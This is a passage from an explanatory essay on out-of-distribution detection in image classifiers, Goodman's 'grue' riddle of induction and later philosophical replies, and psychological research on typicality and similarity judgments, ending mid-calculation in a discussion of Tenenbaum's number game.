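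The main support for continuing to use features is experimental. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) moves extreme training features closer to the centre, where most training features lie, and reports better detection by several distance-based methods on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This can improve the distances, but it can't separate cats from dogs if the network's features don't distinguish them.

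Richer features address more of the objection. A network that has learned a thousand classes needs many more distinctions than one that has learned three. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps, but they found that the gains were slow. For the largest network they tested, trained on internet-scale data, the limit set by the linear classifier was still more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector was well below that limit.

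### Should a detector flag changed conditions?

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count every photograph of a known class as normal, because a classifier should be able to classify it correctly. On this view, raising an alarm for the beagle in snow would be a mistake, and the classifier should be improved instead.

Li and colleagues similarly argue that using a network's predictions to detect mild changes, such as noise or images from another hospital, works against its design, because engineers build networks so that these changes do not affect the predictions. Training a network to be unsure about outliers can also reduce its accuracy on known classes under changed conditions. When they did this with CIFAR-10, that accuracy fell by more than 10%.

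Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, reply that some changes make the task impossible. If ink covers the edge of a mole, the mole is still malignant or benign, but the photograph may no longer contain enough evidence to tell which. They argue that a detector should flag such an image even if a classifier labels it correctly by luck. They accept that there is no universal boundary between harmless changes and those that make the task impossible, so they state which changes count as novel in each test.

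They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether detectors noticed images with ink or charts in them. They did the same for ink on metal nuts and pills, and for artificial squares on chest X-rays. They compared 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on three kinds of network, and labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object.

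Detectors performed better when the objects' colour resembled that of the image region the classifier had learned to use. Skin lesions are reddish, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. This is called the invisible gorilla effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

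Averaged over the two real skin tests, AUROC was lower for dissimilar colours by 7.1 percentage points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for confidence-based ones. Purple ink also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 points, and black ink reduced it by 9.

Only 22 images had red ink and no other colour, against 839 with black, so the two groups might have differed in ways other than colour. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts digitally, and the effect remained for most detectors. The X-ray test is stronger still, because it changed the training images instead of the foreign object. Hearts are bright in ordinary X-rays, and with a classifier trained on these, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, the same dark squares became easier to detect than the bright ones.

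The factory results are weaker evidence. On metal nuts, the nearest-neighbour AUROC fell from 0.71 for blue ink to 0.37 for black, but there were only eight images of each. Anthony and colleagues counted a colour as similar to the nut if their average red, green and blue values were within 42 units of each other. Blue was 40.9 units away and black 45.1, so only blue counted as similar, though the two were almost equally far from the nut. They also used the test images to choose each detector's settings separately for each type of foreign object. With some settings, red ink was no easier to detect than the other colours.

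Their explanation is that differences in colour lie mostly along directions in which the training features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. They used the colour charts to find the five directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours, then removed them and tested the detectors on ink. This reduced the gap between colours for several feature-based methods. The directions carried over from charts to ink, unlike those that Li and colleagues chose for ImageNet-OOD, perhaps because colour was the relevant difference in both tests. Randomly varying the colours during training was less reliable, and the strongest version lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points.

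Safety engineers specify in writing which conditions count. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which designers claim that a system is safe. For a car built for Europe, Chinese road signs are outside this domain, as is fog thicker than the designers planned for. A rare European sign is inside the domain even if the network never learned it. An engineer needs to know about both signs, but for different reasons, since the designers promised that the car could handle only the European one.

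A single novelty score doesn't distinguish new kinds of object from changed conditions. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the right response may be to discard an image, clean it up or retrain the network. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, standard detectors separated known images from novel ones well, but their scores for corrupted images and new classes overlapped heavily.

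They also prove that the problem affects any single score. If different images can receive the same score, shifting probability between them changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. For example, if every beagle in snow and every wolf on grass scored 0.7, a thousand of either would produce the same scores. Jaziri and colleagues instead record several measures while a diffusion model, a network that builds images by removing noise in steps, processes the photograph. These measures can show that two kinds of novelty differ, but the user must still decide which kinds should trigger an alarm.

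### Letting the user name the nuisance

In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) let the user specify which properties a detector should ignore, because people rarely know what the next anomaly will look like but often know some properties that shouldn't matter. If every taxi driver in a set of traffic videos is a woman and every bus driver a man, a detector may flag a woman who is driving a bus lawfully. The operator can label the drivers' gender and tell the detector to disregard it.

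The method starts from a network trained on ImageNet and groups the normal images by the value of the nuisance. Within each group, training pushes the features of different images apart until they spread evenly over a sphere. Since the spread is the same for every group, an image's position should no longer indicate its group. A second network is trained to rebuild each image from its features and nuisance label, which discourages the features from losing other information. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest normal image.

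For each dataset, Cohen and colleagues chose the nuisance and withheld some normal combinations from training, such as one car model seen from one angle. A good detector should rank true anomalies above normal images (AUROC near 1) but should not distinguish the withheld combinations from familiar images (AUROC near 0.5). The table compares Red PANDA with an unguided nearest-neighbour detector that uses the same kind of pretrained features.

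| Images | Nuisance | True anomalies, unguided | True anomalies, Red PANDA | Withheld combinations, unguided | Withheld combinations, Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | camera angle | 0.946 | 0.985 | 0.564 | 0.506 |
| Toy objects | camera direction | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.819 | 0.581 |
| Shoes | photograph or sketch | 0.500 | 0.781 | 0.631 | 0.711 |

Guidance worked well on the cars and toys. On the shoes, it made true anomalies detectable, but the withheld combinations still looked novel, even more than they did without guidance. Cohen and colleagues expect problems when the groups contain very different things, because equal spreads don't guarantee that matching images land in the same place in feature space. They also warn that such methods do less well on ordinary photographs than on curated sets like these.

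Even if a user doesn't specify which differences between photographs to ignore, a pretrained network already discounts some of them. Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained to classify ImageNet emphasise the main object in the centre of the picture and respond less to other properties. Similarly, a network trained to ignore rotation is poor at detecting objects that are the wrong way up.

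Labeling the background as a nuisance would not be enough to make Red PANDA ignore the snow behind the beagle. Red PANDA learns to ignore a property by comparing images with different values of it, and in all three tests the training set included every value of the nuisance. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, every image has the same background label, and the network has no examples from which to learn that snow doesn't matter.

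## Emeralds: Goodman's riddle about which predicates to project

If every dog in a set of photographs stands on grass, nothing in the set shows whether "dog" or "dog on grass" is the right description. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used emeralds to show that a version of this problem affects every generalization from examples.

An instance of a generalization doesn't always support it. The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* present the rule that every instance does as a tempting but false first step towards a logic of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives two examples. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same grammatical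 form, so grammar can't explain the difference.

A *predicate* is an expression that is true of some things and not of others, such as "green" or "is a third son". Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if observed instances can support extending it to unobserved ones. His riddle is how to tell which predicates are projectible.

### Grue

Pick a future date, such as the start of 2050. Goodman's invented predicate "grue" is true of a thing in exactly two cases:

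- someone examines it before 2050, and it is green
- nobody examines it before 2050, and it is blue

No stone has to change colour to be grue. If all emeralds are grue, the ones examined before 2050 are green and all the others, including those that nobody ever digs up, are blue. (Jewellers call a stone an emerald only if it is green, so the example works best if we imagine identifying emeralds by some other property, such as their crystal structure.)

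Every emerald examined so far is green, and someone examined it before 2050, so every one is also grue. After 1,000 emeralds, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each have 1,000 positive instances and no negative ones. In terms of probability, if E is the evidence from those stones,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | all green) / P(E | all grue).

Both hypotheses imply that the examined stones are green, so the observations have probability 1 under each and the odds between the hypotheses do not change. Someone who initially thought "all green" a million times more probable than "all grue" will still think so after examining 1,000 emeralds, and for the same reasons.

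The evidence rules out many other hypotheses, including "all emeralds are red" and every version of grue whose date passed before someone examined a new green emerald. But infinitely many versions with later dates remain, and they make conflicting predictions.

### Which stone is the novel one?

A green emerald mined in 2051 would be ordinary to someone who thinks in terms of green and blue, but to someone who thinks in terms of grue, it would be the first exception ever found.

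The same thing happens with distances. A stone's hue can be measured as a wavelength of light in nanometres, with 440 to 500 counting as blue and 500 to 560 as green. Its *recoded hue* is the same number if the stone is first examined before 2050, and 1,000 minus that number otherwise. Anyone who knows when a stone was first examined can convert either number into the other.

| Stone | Hue | Recoded hue |
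|---|---|---|
| Typical emerald examined so far | 530 | 530 |
| Green emerald first examined in 2051 | 530 | 470 |
| Blue emerald first examined in 2051 | 470 | 530 |

A detector that scores new stones by their distance from the known ones gives the green emerald 0 and the blue one 60 if it measures distance in hue. If it uses the recoded hue, the scores are swapped.

This case is harder than the particle collisions, where taking logarithms at least changed the spread of the known events. The two hues are identical for any stone examined before 2050, so until then no test on the known emeralds can show which one a detector is using.

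### Why it doesn't help that grue mentions a date

Many people first reply that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition refers to a particular time. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, proposed a rule of this kind in 1947. He held that projectible predicates are purely qualitative, which excludes any predicate whose definition names a time or place.

Goodman answered with a second invented predicate, "bleen", which reverses the colours:

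| | Green thing | Blue thing |
|---|---|---|
| Examined before 2050 | grue | bleen |
| Not examined before 2050 | bleen | grue |

People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Carnap's rule therefore excludes grue if we start from English and green if we start from their language. The two sets of definitions are symmetric, so no test of grammar or meaning can separate the good predicates from the bad ones.

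A better objection is that people in a windowless room without a calendar can sort green stones from blue ones but not grue stones from bleen ones. This is true of people, but a creature whose colour vision swapped green and blue at the start of 2050 could sort grue from bleen and not green from blue, so the objection depends on human eyes and not on the words.

A spectrometer also measures hue without using the date, so a grue speaker has to redefine its readings, the laws of optics, and the chemistry that explains why emeralds are green. If she redefines only some of these, her science has a break in 2050 that ours lacks. If she redefines them all, the symmetry between her language and ours returns. Adopting grue therefore takes much more revision than it first appears to, but this doesn't show that the full translation is wrong.

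### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution was to look at how people have used predicates in the past. A predicate is *entrenched* to the extent that people have often projected it, or another predicate true of the same things. A hypothesis is then projectible if it meets four conditions:

1. It has some positive instances.
2. It has no negative ones.
3. Some of its instances are still unexamined.
4. Every hypothesis that conflicts with it loses to one with better-entrenched predicates.

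"All emeralds are green" meets all four conditions for projectibility, because people have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue". If two hypotheses conflict and neither is better entrenched, Goodman counts both as nonprojectible. A newly coined scientific term can inherit entrenchment from the older term it derives from.

The rule is definite, but it counts only how often people have projected a predicate. Counting successes instead would not help, since until 2050 every prediction made with "grue" does just as well as the matching one made with "green". Under this rule, a community that had long projected "grue" would be as entitled to expect blue emeralds as we are to expect green ones.

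Goodman accepted that his account described a practice and did not justify it from outside. He thought the same was true of deduction, where we accept a rule of logic because it agrees with the inferences we find valid, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. John Rawls later named this mutual adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. Goodman's solution assumes that people already share a vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes projectibility essentially a matter of the language we use and have used.

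### Natural kinds and natural properties

In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine gave what he called the intuitive answer, similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. Green things, or at least green emeralds, form a *kind*, and a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the members of a kind. Quine immediately added that similarity has a dubious scientific standing, which is why the riddle remains a puzzle.

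Quine thought people are born with a standard of similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example that someone rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. He argued that without such a standard, nobody could form a habit, because everything would seem equally alike. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggested that natural selection explains why this sense of similarity works, and that science gradually replaces it with standards based on theory.

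This explains why people expect green emeralds, but it does not show that they are right, because natural selection has operated only before 2050. An animal that chose its berries by grue and bleen would have eaten the same berries as one that chose them by colour. Scientists developed their standards through inductions that used the usual predicates, so those standards don't provide an independent check either.

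Quine also considered it conceivable that no projectible predicate has a projectible opposite. If "resembles the known examples" is projectible, then "does not resemble them" may not be. Detecting one novel item would then give no reason to expect the next novel item to be like it. Network defenders face this difficulty when they train only on known attacks.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, looked for the standard in the world instead of in people. Starting with *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that a small minority of properties are *perfectly natural*. Physics aims to list them, and mass and charge are likely examples. The longer the definition another property needs in terms of these, the less natural it is. Green needs a long definition, and grue needs a longer one, because it has to define both green and blue and add a date.

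Lewis's proposal breaks the symmetry between the two languages, because only one of them can have basic words that are closer to the natural properties. In principle this gives a criterion, but applying it requires knowing which properties are perfectly natural, and physicists learn that by induction. If "grue" and "bleen" were basic, "green" would have the longer definition, so definition length can't be used to compare predicates until the basic words are fixed. Measuring length in a programming language raises the same question about the choice of language, as a later section explains.

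Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sided with Goodman. He accepted that some classifications are more natural than others, but denied that there is any well-defined class of natural kinds. In his view there are only *relevant* kinds, those that suit some purpose. This fits how gemologists work, but does not explain why grue is a poor choice for almost every purpose anyone has.

### Convex regions

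Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, proposed a geometric test for natural properties. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he represents things as points in spaces whose axes are qualities, such as the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. A natural property is a *convex* region of one such space, which means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

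Grue fails because it combines colour with time and so isn't a region of colour space. If we add the date of first examination as an axis, grue also fails because its region isn't convex. A green stone first examined in 2040 (hue 530) and a blue one first examined in 2080 (hue 470) are both grue. The start of 2050 is a quarter of the way along the line between them, where the hue is 515. A stone with that hue is green, and a green stone first examined then is not grue. The region for green is convex because it is a straight band from 500 to 560 at every date.

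If the axis is the recoded hue, though, grue is the straight band from 500 to 560 and green is the region with a break in it, so the convexity test gives opposite answers for the same stones. The sudden jump in 2050 is not enough reason to exclude such recodings, because colours form a circle, and turning that circle gradually over a day would be a continuous and reversible change of coordinates.

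Gärdenfors takes the axes of his spaces from perception, learning, culture or scientific theory, and does not claim that convexity works in every space. Given those axes, his test is more informative than Quine's appeal to kinds, since anyone can check whether a region is convex. It also applies to a new predicate with no history of use, whereas entrenchment applies only if the predicate is related to an older one. The convexity test does not justify the choice of axes.

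### What if nobody had examined the stone?

Frank Jackson argued in *Grue* (1975) that the mistake is in the inference, not the predicate "grue", and that people make the same mistake with ordinary predicates. Suppose every lobster someone has seen was red and had been cooked. This is no evidence that live lobsters are red, because the person knows that the cooked ones would not have been red if nobody had cooked them.

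Jackson's general rule is that observing G in some items with property H does not support extending G to items without H, if we know that the observed items would have lacked G without H. Here H is "examined before 2050" and G is "grue". If nobody had examined an emerald before 2050, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue, because a green stone is grue only if someone examines it before then. The rule therefore blocks the inference to grue and allows the one to green.

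The rule doesn't mention a vocabulary, and it explains why grue seems like a trick. But it relies on knowing what colour an emerald would have been if no one had examined it, and every emerald anyone has seen has been examined. A consistent grue speaker would say that examining a stone makes no difference to whether it is *grue*, so the stone would have been blue if it had not been examined. Goodman would add that supporting claims about what would have happened is part of what makes a generalization lawlike, and the riddle is how to recognize lawlike generalizations.

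The best defence of Jackson is that we know a great deal about light and crystals, and none of it suggests that looking at a stone affects its colour. This gives any working scientist a good reason to reject grue, but someone who did not yet have any scientific knowledge could not use it, because that knowledge came from projecting predicates like "green".

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a mathematical counterpart to Quine's remark that everything would seem equally alike without an inborn standard. His result, the *ugly duckling theorem*, is named after the Hans Christian Andersen story.

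If we treat a predicate as the set of objects it is true of, then n distinguishable objects have 2ⁿ possible predicates, because each object is either in the set or not. A predicate true of both A and B must include those two, but each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. With ten objects, for example, any two share 256 of the 1,024 possible predicates. If similarity is the number of shared predicates, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

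With three objects there are eight predicates. For three emeralds, each of the eight has a name:

| Predicate | Green, examined in 2026 | Green, first examined in 2051 | Blue, first examined in 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald | yes | yes | yes |
| Green | yes | yes | no |
| Grue | yes | no | yes |
| Not examined before 2050 | no | yes | yes |
| Examined before 2050 | yes | no | no |
| Bleen | no | yes | no |
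| Blue | no | no | yes |
| Ruby | no | no | no |

Each pair of stones shares exactly two predicates, "emerald" and one other. The first two share "green", the first and third share "grue", and the last two share "not examined before 2050". If we also count the predicates that both stones lack, the pairs are still tied, because each pair agrees on four of the eight.

If "green" counts double, the pair of green stones scores 3 and the other pairs still score 2, so the extra point makes the blue stone the odd one out. If "grue" counts double instead, the green stone from 2051 is the odd one out.

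Nobody uses all possible predicates, which is how people avoid the theorem's conclusion in practice. But choosing a short list of predicates is also a choice of weights, with zero for every predicate left out. The theorem rules out a similarity measure that gives all predicates equal weight but still rates some things as more alike than others.

### Similar in what respect?

Goodman makes the same count in his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", which appeared in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He leaves out the predicate that is true of nothing, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 predicates in all. He adds that if the universe is infinite, every pair of things shares infinitely many predicates, so the counts are again equal.

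He considers weighting properties by their importance, but objects that importance changes with context and interests. At an airport check-in desk, a passer-by may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. In another of his examples, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one, so the third looks like the odd one out. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, so for someone thirsty the odd one out is the acid.

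Goodman compares similarity to motion. Saying that two things are similar is incomplete until we say in what respect, just as saying that something moves is incomplete until we say relative to what. But while a frame of reference completes a statement about motion, naming the respect makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Saying that two stones are similar in being green just means that both are green.

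Goodman also denies that similarity can guide predictions. He writes that the future is certain to resemble the past in some way, because anything that could happen would resemble it in some way. If a scientist has plotted several measurements of pressure against volume, any next point lies on some curve that passes through all the earlier ones. He suggests that the predictions we are willing to make determine what we call similar, and not the reverse.

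Plato's *Protagoras* contains an old reply to the claim that everything resembles everything. In a passage that Evolving Thoughts sets beside Goodman's essay, Protagoras grants that even black resembles white in some way, but says it is unfair to call things alike because of one small point in common. This is a reasonable description of how people talk, and it amounts to asking for properties to be weighted. Lewis's followers can supply the weights by counting only natural properties, but they still have to identify which properties are natural.

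A more effective reply is that similarity is often a matter of degree. "This stone is closer in hue to that one" does not reduce to a list of shared predicates, so the word "similar" still adds meaning after we have named the respect in which things are compared. Distances in a feature space are useful for the same reason. Goodman responds that even one quality can have several legitimate orderings. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave above, yet musicians have good reason to group the two Cs together.

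Psychologists can map colours or tones by asking people to compare them in pairs, and Goodman agrees that such a map can serve as a standard. But he thinks the experiments create a measure of similarity more than they discover one. Checking the map against everyday judgments would require specifying the normal conditions for making those judgments, and he sees no satisfactory way to do that.

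## Birds, numbers and countries: how people judge typicality and similarity

If people shared one stable sense of similarity, a designer could copy it and use it to decide which items are novel, despite Goodman's doubts about mapping it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected enough similarity judgments to test whether people do share one.

### Typical members share the most attributes

An item's *typicality* is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. Most people call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Familiarity is not the main reason, even though people see more robins. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, points out that someone may see rugs and tables every day and still find tables much more typical of furniture.

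Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that typical members are those that share the most attributes with the rest of the category. They took 20 items from each of six categories and had 400 students list the items' attributes. Twenty students worked on each item, with a minute and a half per item. Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, so an attribute found in 15 of the 20 vehicles added 15 to the score of each of those vehicles. They called an item's total its *family resemblance* and compared it with typicality ratings from an earlier study.

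| Category | Correlation of family resemblance with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four of the six categories had one attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none. Students who heard this often insisted that there must be many common attributes, even though they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suspect that people think of the best examples, such as chairs and sofas, which do have a lot in common.

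These results look like a novelty score. For five of the categories, other students rated the similarity of every pair of items, and a computer placed the items in a three-dimensional map to match the ratings. The farther an item lay from the centre of the map, the lower its family resemblance, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.95. Replacing the attribute counts with their logarithms hardly changed the correlations with typicality, so the result does not depend on one exact set of weights. It does depend on the attributes that students thought of in 90 seconds, given only the item's name.

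### Better and worse even numbers

Many psychologists took graded typicality as a sign that categories have no sharp boundaries. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this by repeating the usual experiments with categories that do have sharp boundaries, such as odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures. People still rated some members as better examples than others, and they confirmed an item's membership faster when it was a good example. In a third experiment, new subjects first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They judged "odd number" to be well defined, then rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

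People report that 400 is a better even number than 798. A detector that used typicality as its novelty score could therefore flag 798 but not 400, although both are even in exactly the same sense. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people may have both a definition of a concept and a quick way of recognising its members, and that typicality comes from the latter.

Typicality and membership are not entirely separate in practice. Educated adults are more likely to agree that an equilateral triangle is a triangle than that a scalene one is, even though they know the definition. A typicality score can therefore be a fair model of people's mistakes about membership without being a model of membership itself.

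Evidence for fuzzy boundaries has to come from decisions about membership. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 college students decide, in each of two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answer about bookends in the second session. According to *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, an online essay, they changed their minds about 22% of the intermediate items and under 3% of the clear ones. These disagreements and changes are much better evidence that "furniture" has no definite edge than any rating of how typical chairs and telephones are.

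*Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) reviews half a century of this research and concludes that concepts differ in what makes them right or wrong. Some depend on the physical world as experts describe it, so whales and bats are both mammals although they look nothing alike. Others depend on social convention, and the rest on a person's own experience. In 2006, astronomers voted to change which objects count as planets, excluding Pluto although its resemblance to the other planets had not changed.

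### When the best example is an extreme one

Some categories, such as "foods to eat on a diet", exist only because someone has a goal. The American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called these categories *goal-derived*, and in 1985 he compared them with ordinary ones such as fruit. Closeness to the average member predicted typicality well in the ordinary categories but hardly at all in the goal-derived ones. An item in a goal-derived category was typical if it came close to an *ideal*, such as having no calories, or if people had often met it as a member of the category.

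Suppose the known diet foods have 20, 30, 50 and 60 calories a serving, an average of 40. A new food with 0 calories and one with 80 are equally far from the average, so they get the same novelty score if novelty is measured by that distance. But a dieter considers the 0-calorie food an excellent example of a diet food and the 80-calorie food a poor one. A detector that flags whatever lies far from the known examples would flag the 0-calorie food, even though no diet food could have fewer calories.

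Later research found that ideals also matter in ordinary categories. Tree experts, for instance, judged how good an example a tree was by how closely it matched an ideal rather than the average tree.

Typicality judgments also depend on the point of view a person takes. Barsalou and a colleague asked Americans to rate birds as an average American would, and the participants rated robins and eagles as more typical than swans and peacocks. When asked to take the view of an average Chinese citizen, they reversed the order. One person can therefore rank the same birds in two ways when asked to. The second set of ratings doesn't show what people in China think, because it records only Americans' guesses.

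### China and North Korea

Typicality concerns an item and a category, while similarity concerns two items. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that similarity is often not a distance, because a distance must be the same in both directions and people's similarity judgments may not be.

Tversky made 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred for comparing them. Sixty-six chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three chose the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the less prominent country first. This famous result concerns the choice of a sentence, so Tversky tested the similarity judgments separately. He gave the pairs to two groups of 77 students, reversed the order within each pair for the second group, and asked for ratings on a 20-point scale. On average, students rated the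 less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. The difference was statistically reliable but far less lopsided than the 66-to-3 split in sentence choice.

Asymmetry also appeared in a task that didn't involve ratings. Thirty-two people saw two block letters flash one after the other on a noisy screen and pressed a key to say whether they were the same. One letter, known in advance, served as the standard. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was part of the other letter.

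Lance Rips found a similar effect with birds in 1975. He told people that one species on an island had caught a contagious disease and asked how far it would spread to the others. They expected it to spread more readily from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins.

### The contrast model

Tversky replaced points in a space with sets of features. If A and B are the features of items a and b, the similarity of a to b is

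S(a, b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A).

A∩B contains the features a and b share, A−B those only a has, and B−A those only b has. f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus mainly on a, so α is larger than β and the features only a has reduce the similarity more than those only b has.

Suppose the features that North Korea and China share have a prominence of 6, those unique to North Korea 2, and those unique to China 8. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 2.8, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 6 − 6.4 − 0.4 = −0.8. When people judge how similar the two countries are to each other, neither is the focus, so α equals β and the order makes no difference.

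No metric reproduces the first two numbers, since it has only one distance for the pair. But if f simply adds up over features, a little algebra gives

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)·(f(B) − f(A)).

The asymmetry comes entirely from one number per item, its total prominence. Defenders of spatial models, including Robert Nosofsky in 1991, used this kind of structure to argue that people could have a symmetric sense of similarity plus a bias towards some items. Carol Krumhansl had suggested in 1978 that the extra number might reflect how crowded an item's neighbourhood is, so that the same distance counts for more in a dense region. The local outlier factor, which picked out a glucose reading of 87 among tightly packed ones, uses the same idea. Asymmetric ratings therefore show that distances on a map of similarity are not enough to predict the ratings, but they don't by themselves refute the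 map.

### Jamaica, Cuba and Russia

A metric must also obey the triangle inequality. Tversky adapts a counterexample from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

He recognised that this is less decisive than it looks. Suppose people rate three dissimilarities as 2, 3 and 10. The last is more than the sum of the others, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 8 and 15, which satisfies the triangle inequality and keeps the same order. Ratings rarely have a known zero point, so a researcher can add a constant to make them satisfy the inequality.

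In 1982 Tversky and Itamar Gati closed this loophole by also assuming that distances add up along a straight line. Suppose items vary on two dimensions, with P = (0, 0), Q = (1, 1) and R = (2, 2) on a line and K = (2, 0) at a corner. Then P–Q plus Q–R equals P–R, which by the triangle inequality can't exceed P–K plus K–R. So P–Q can't be larger than P–K while Q–R is also larger than K–R. Yet people often judged both to be larger when they perceived the two dimensions separately. Matching exactly on one dimension seems to bring two items closer than an ordinary distance allows.

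This result is harder for spatial models to explain, because giving each item its own bias doesn't account for it. A supporter of these models can still drop the assumption that distances add, but that assumption is most of what makes a map useful.

### Shepard's law

Roger Shepard made the strongest argument for a psychological space in 1987. He proposed that if something is true of one item, the chance that people extend it to another falls exponentially with the distance between the two items in that space, whatever the items are. He explained this by reasoning that an animal that finds one berry edible can assume that edible berries occupy some region of its space, without knowing the region's size or location.

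In one dimension the region is an interval. If an interval of length s contains the first berry and could lie anywhere around it, it also contains a berry at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or 0 if d is larger than s. Suppose intervals of length s have probability density s·e^(−s). Averaging over all lengths gives

∫ from d to ∞ of (1 − d/s)·s·e^(−s) ds = e^(−d),

which is exactly exponential. Other reasonable assumptions about s give curves close to this one.

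Shepard's evidence came from small sets of simple items, such as tones and colour patches. In 2024 Raja Marjieh and colleagues tested the law on three sets of natural images, using 214,200 existing similarity judgments and 390,819 new judgments about generalisation, and found strong support. But their result, like Shepard's, concerns the shape of the curve once a suitable space has been found. That space comes from people's judgments, so the law can't help anyone choose one without asking people. Under the law, a shorter distance always means greater similarity, but the distances change from one question to the next.

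### Comparison selects the respects

Goodman had argued that calling two things similar is incomplete until someone names the respect in which they are similar. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Douglas Medin, Robert Goldstone and Dedre Gentner replied that people usually don't need to name it, because comparing things brings out certain respects. They showed people an ambiguous drawing next to a clearer one with either three or four prongs, and people tended to describe the ambiguous drawing as having the same number. Some features therefore emerged during the comparison, which is a problem for the contrast model as well as for maps.

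Changes in feature weights could also explain the Jamaica and Russia example. Let the first coordinate be geography and the second politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 9) and Russia at (10, 10). Jamaica and Cuba are 1 apart on geography, Cuba and Russia are 1 apart on politics, and Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart on both. Each set of weights gives a valid metric, but no single metric gives all three distances.

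The features people use to judge similarity also depend on the other options. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so it was natural to group the first set by political system. With Norway instead of Poland, it was natural to separate Scandinavia from central Europe.

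Judgments of similarity and difference are not always opposites. Most students asked to pick the more similar pair chose East and West Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and so did most of those asked to pick the more different pair. People know more about the Germanys, so that pair has more common features and more distinctive ones. Tversky explains that people give common features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. If raters rank items by how different they look from the known examples, the result may therefore not be the reverse of a ranking by similarity.

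### The number game

Tenenbaum's eight subjects, who saw 16, 8, 2 and 64 and accepted the other powers of two, also had to choose respects. His explanation starts with a list of hypotheses about which numbers from 1 to 100 are in the concept. If each example is a random draw from a concept with n members, any particular member has probability 1/n of turning up. Four examples have probability (1/n)⁴. Six numbers are powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 are even, so the examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by

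(1/6)⁴ / (1/50)⁴ = (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800.

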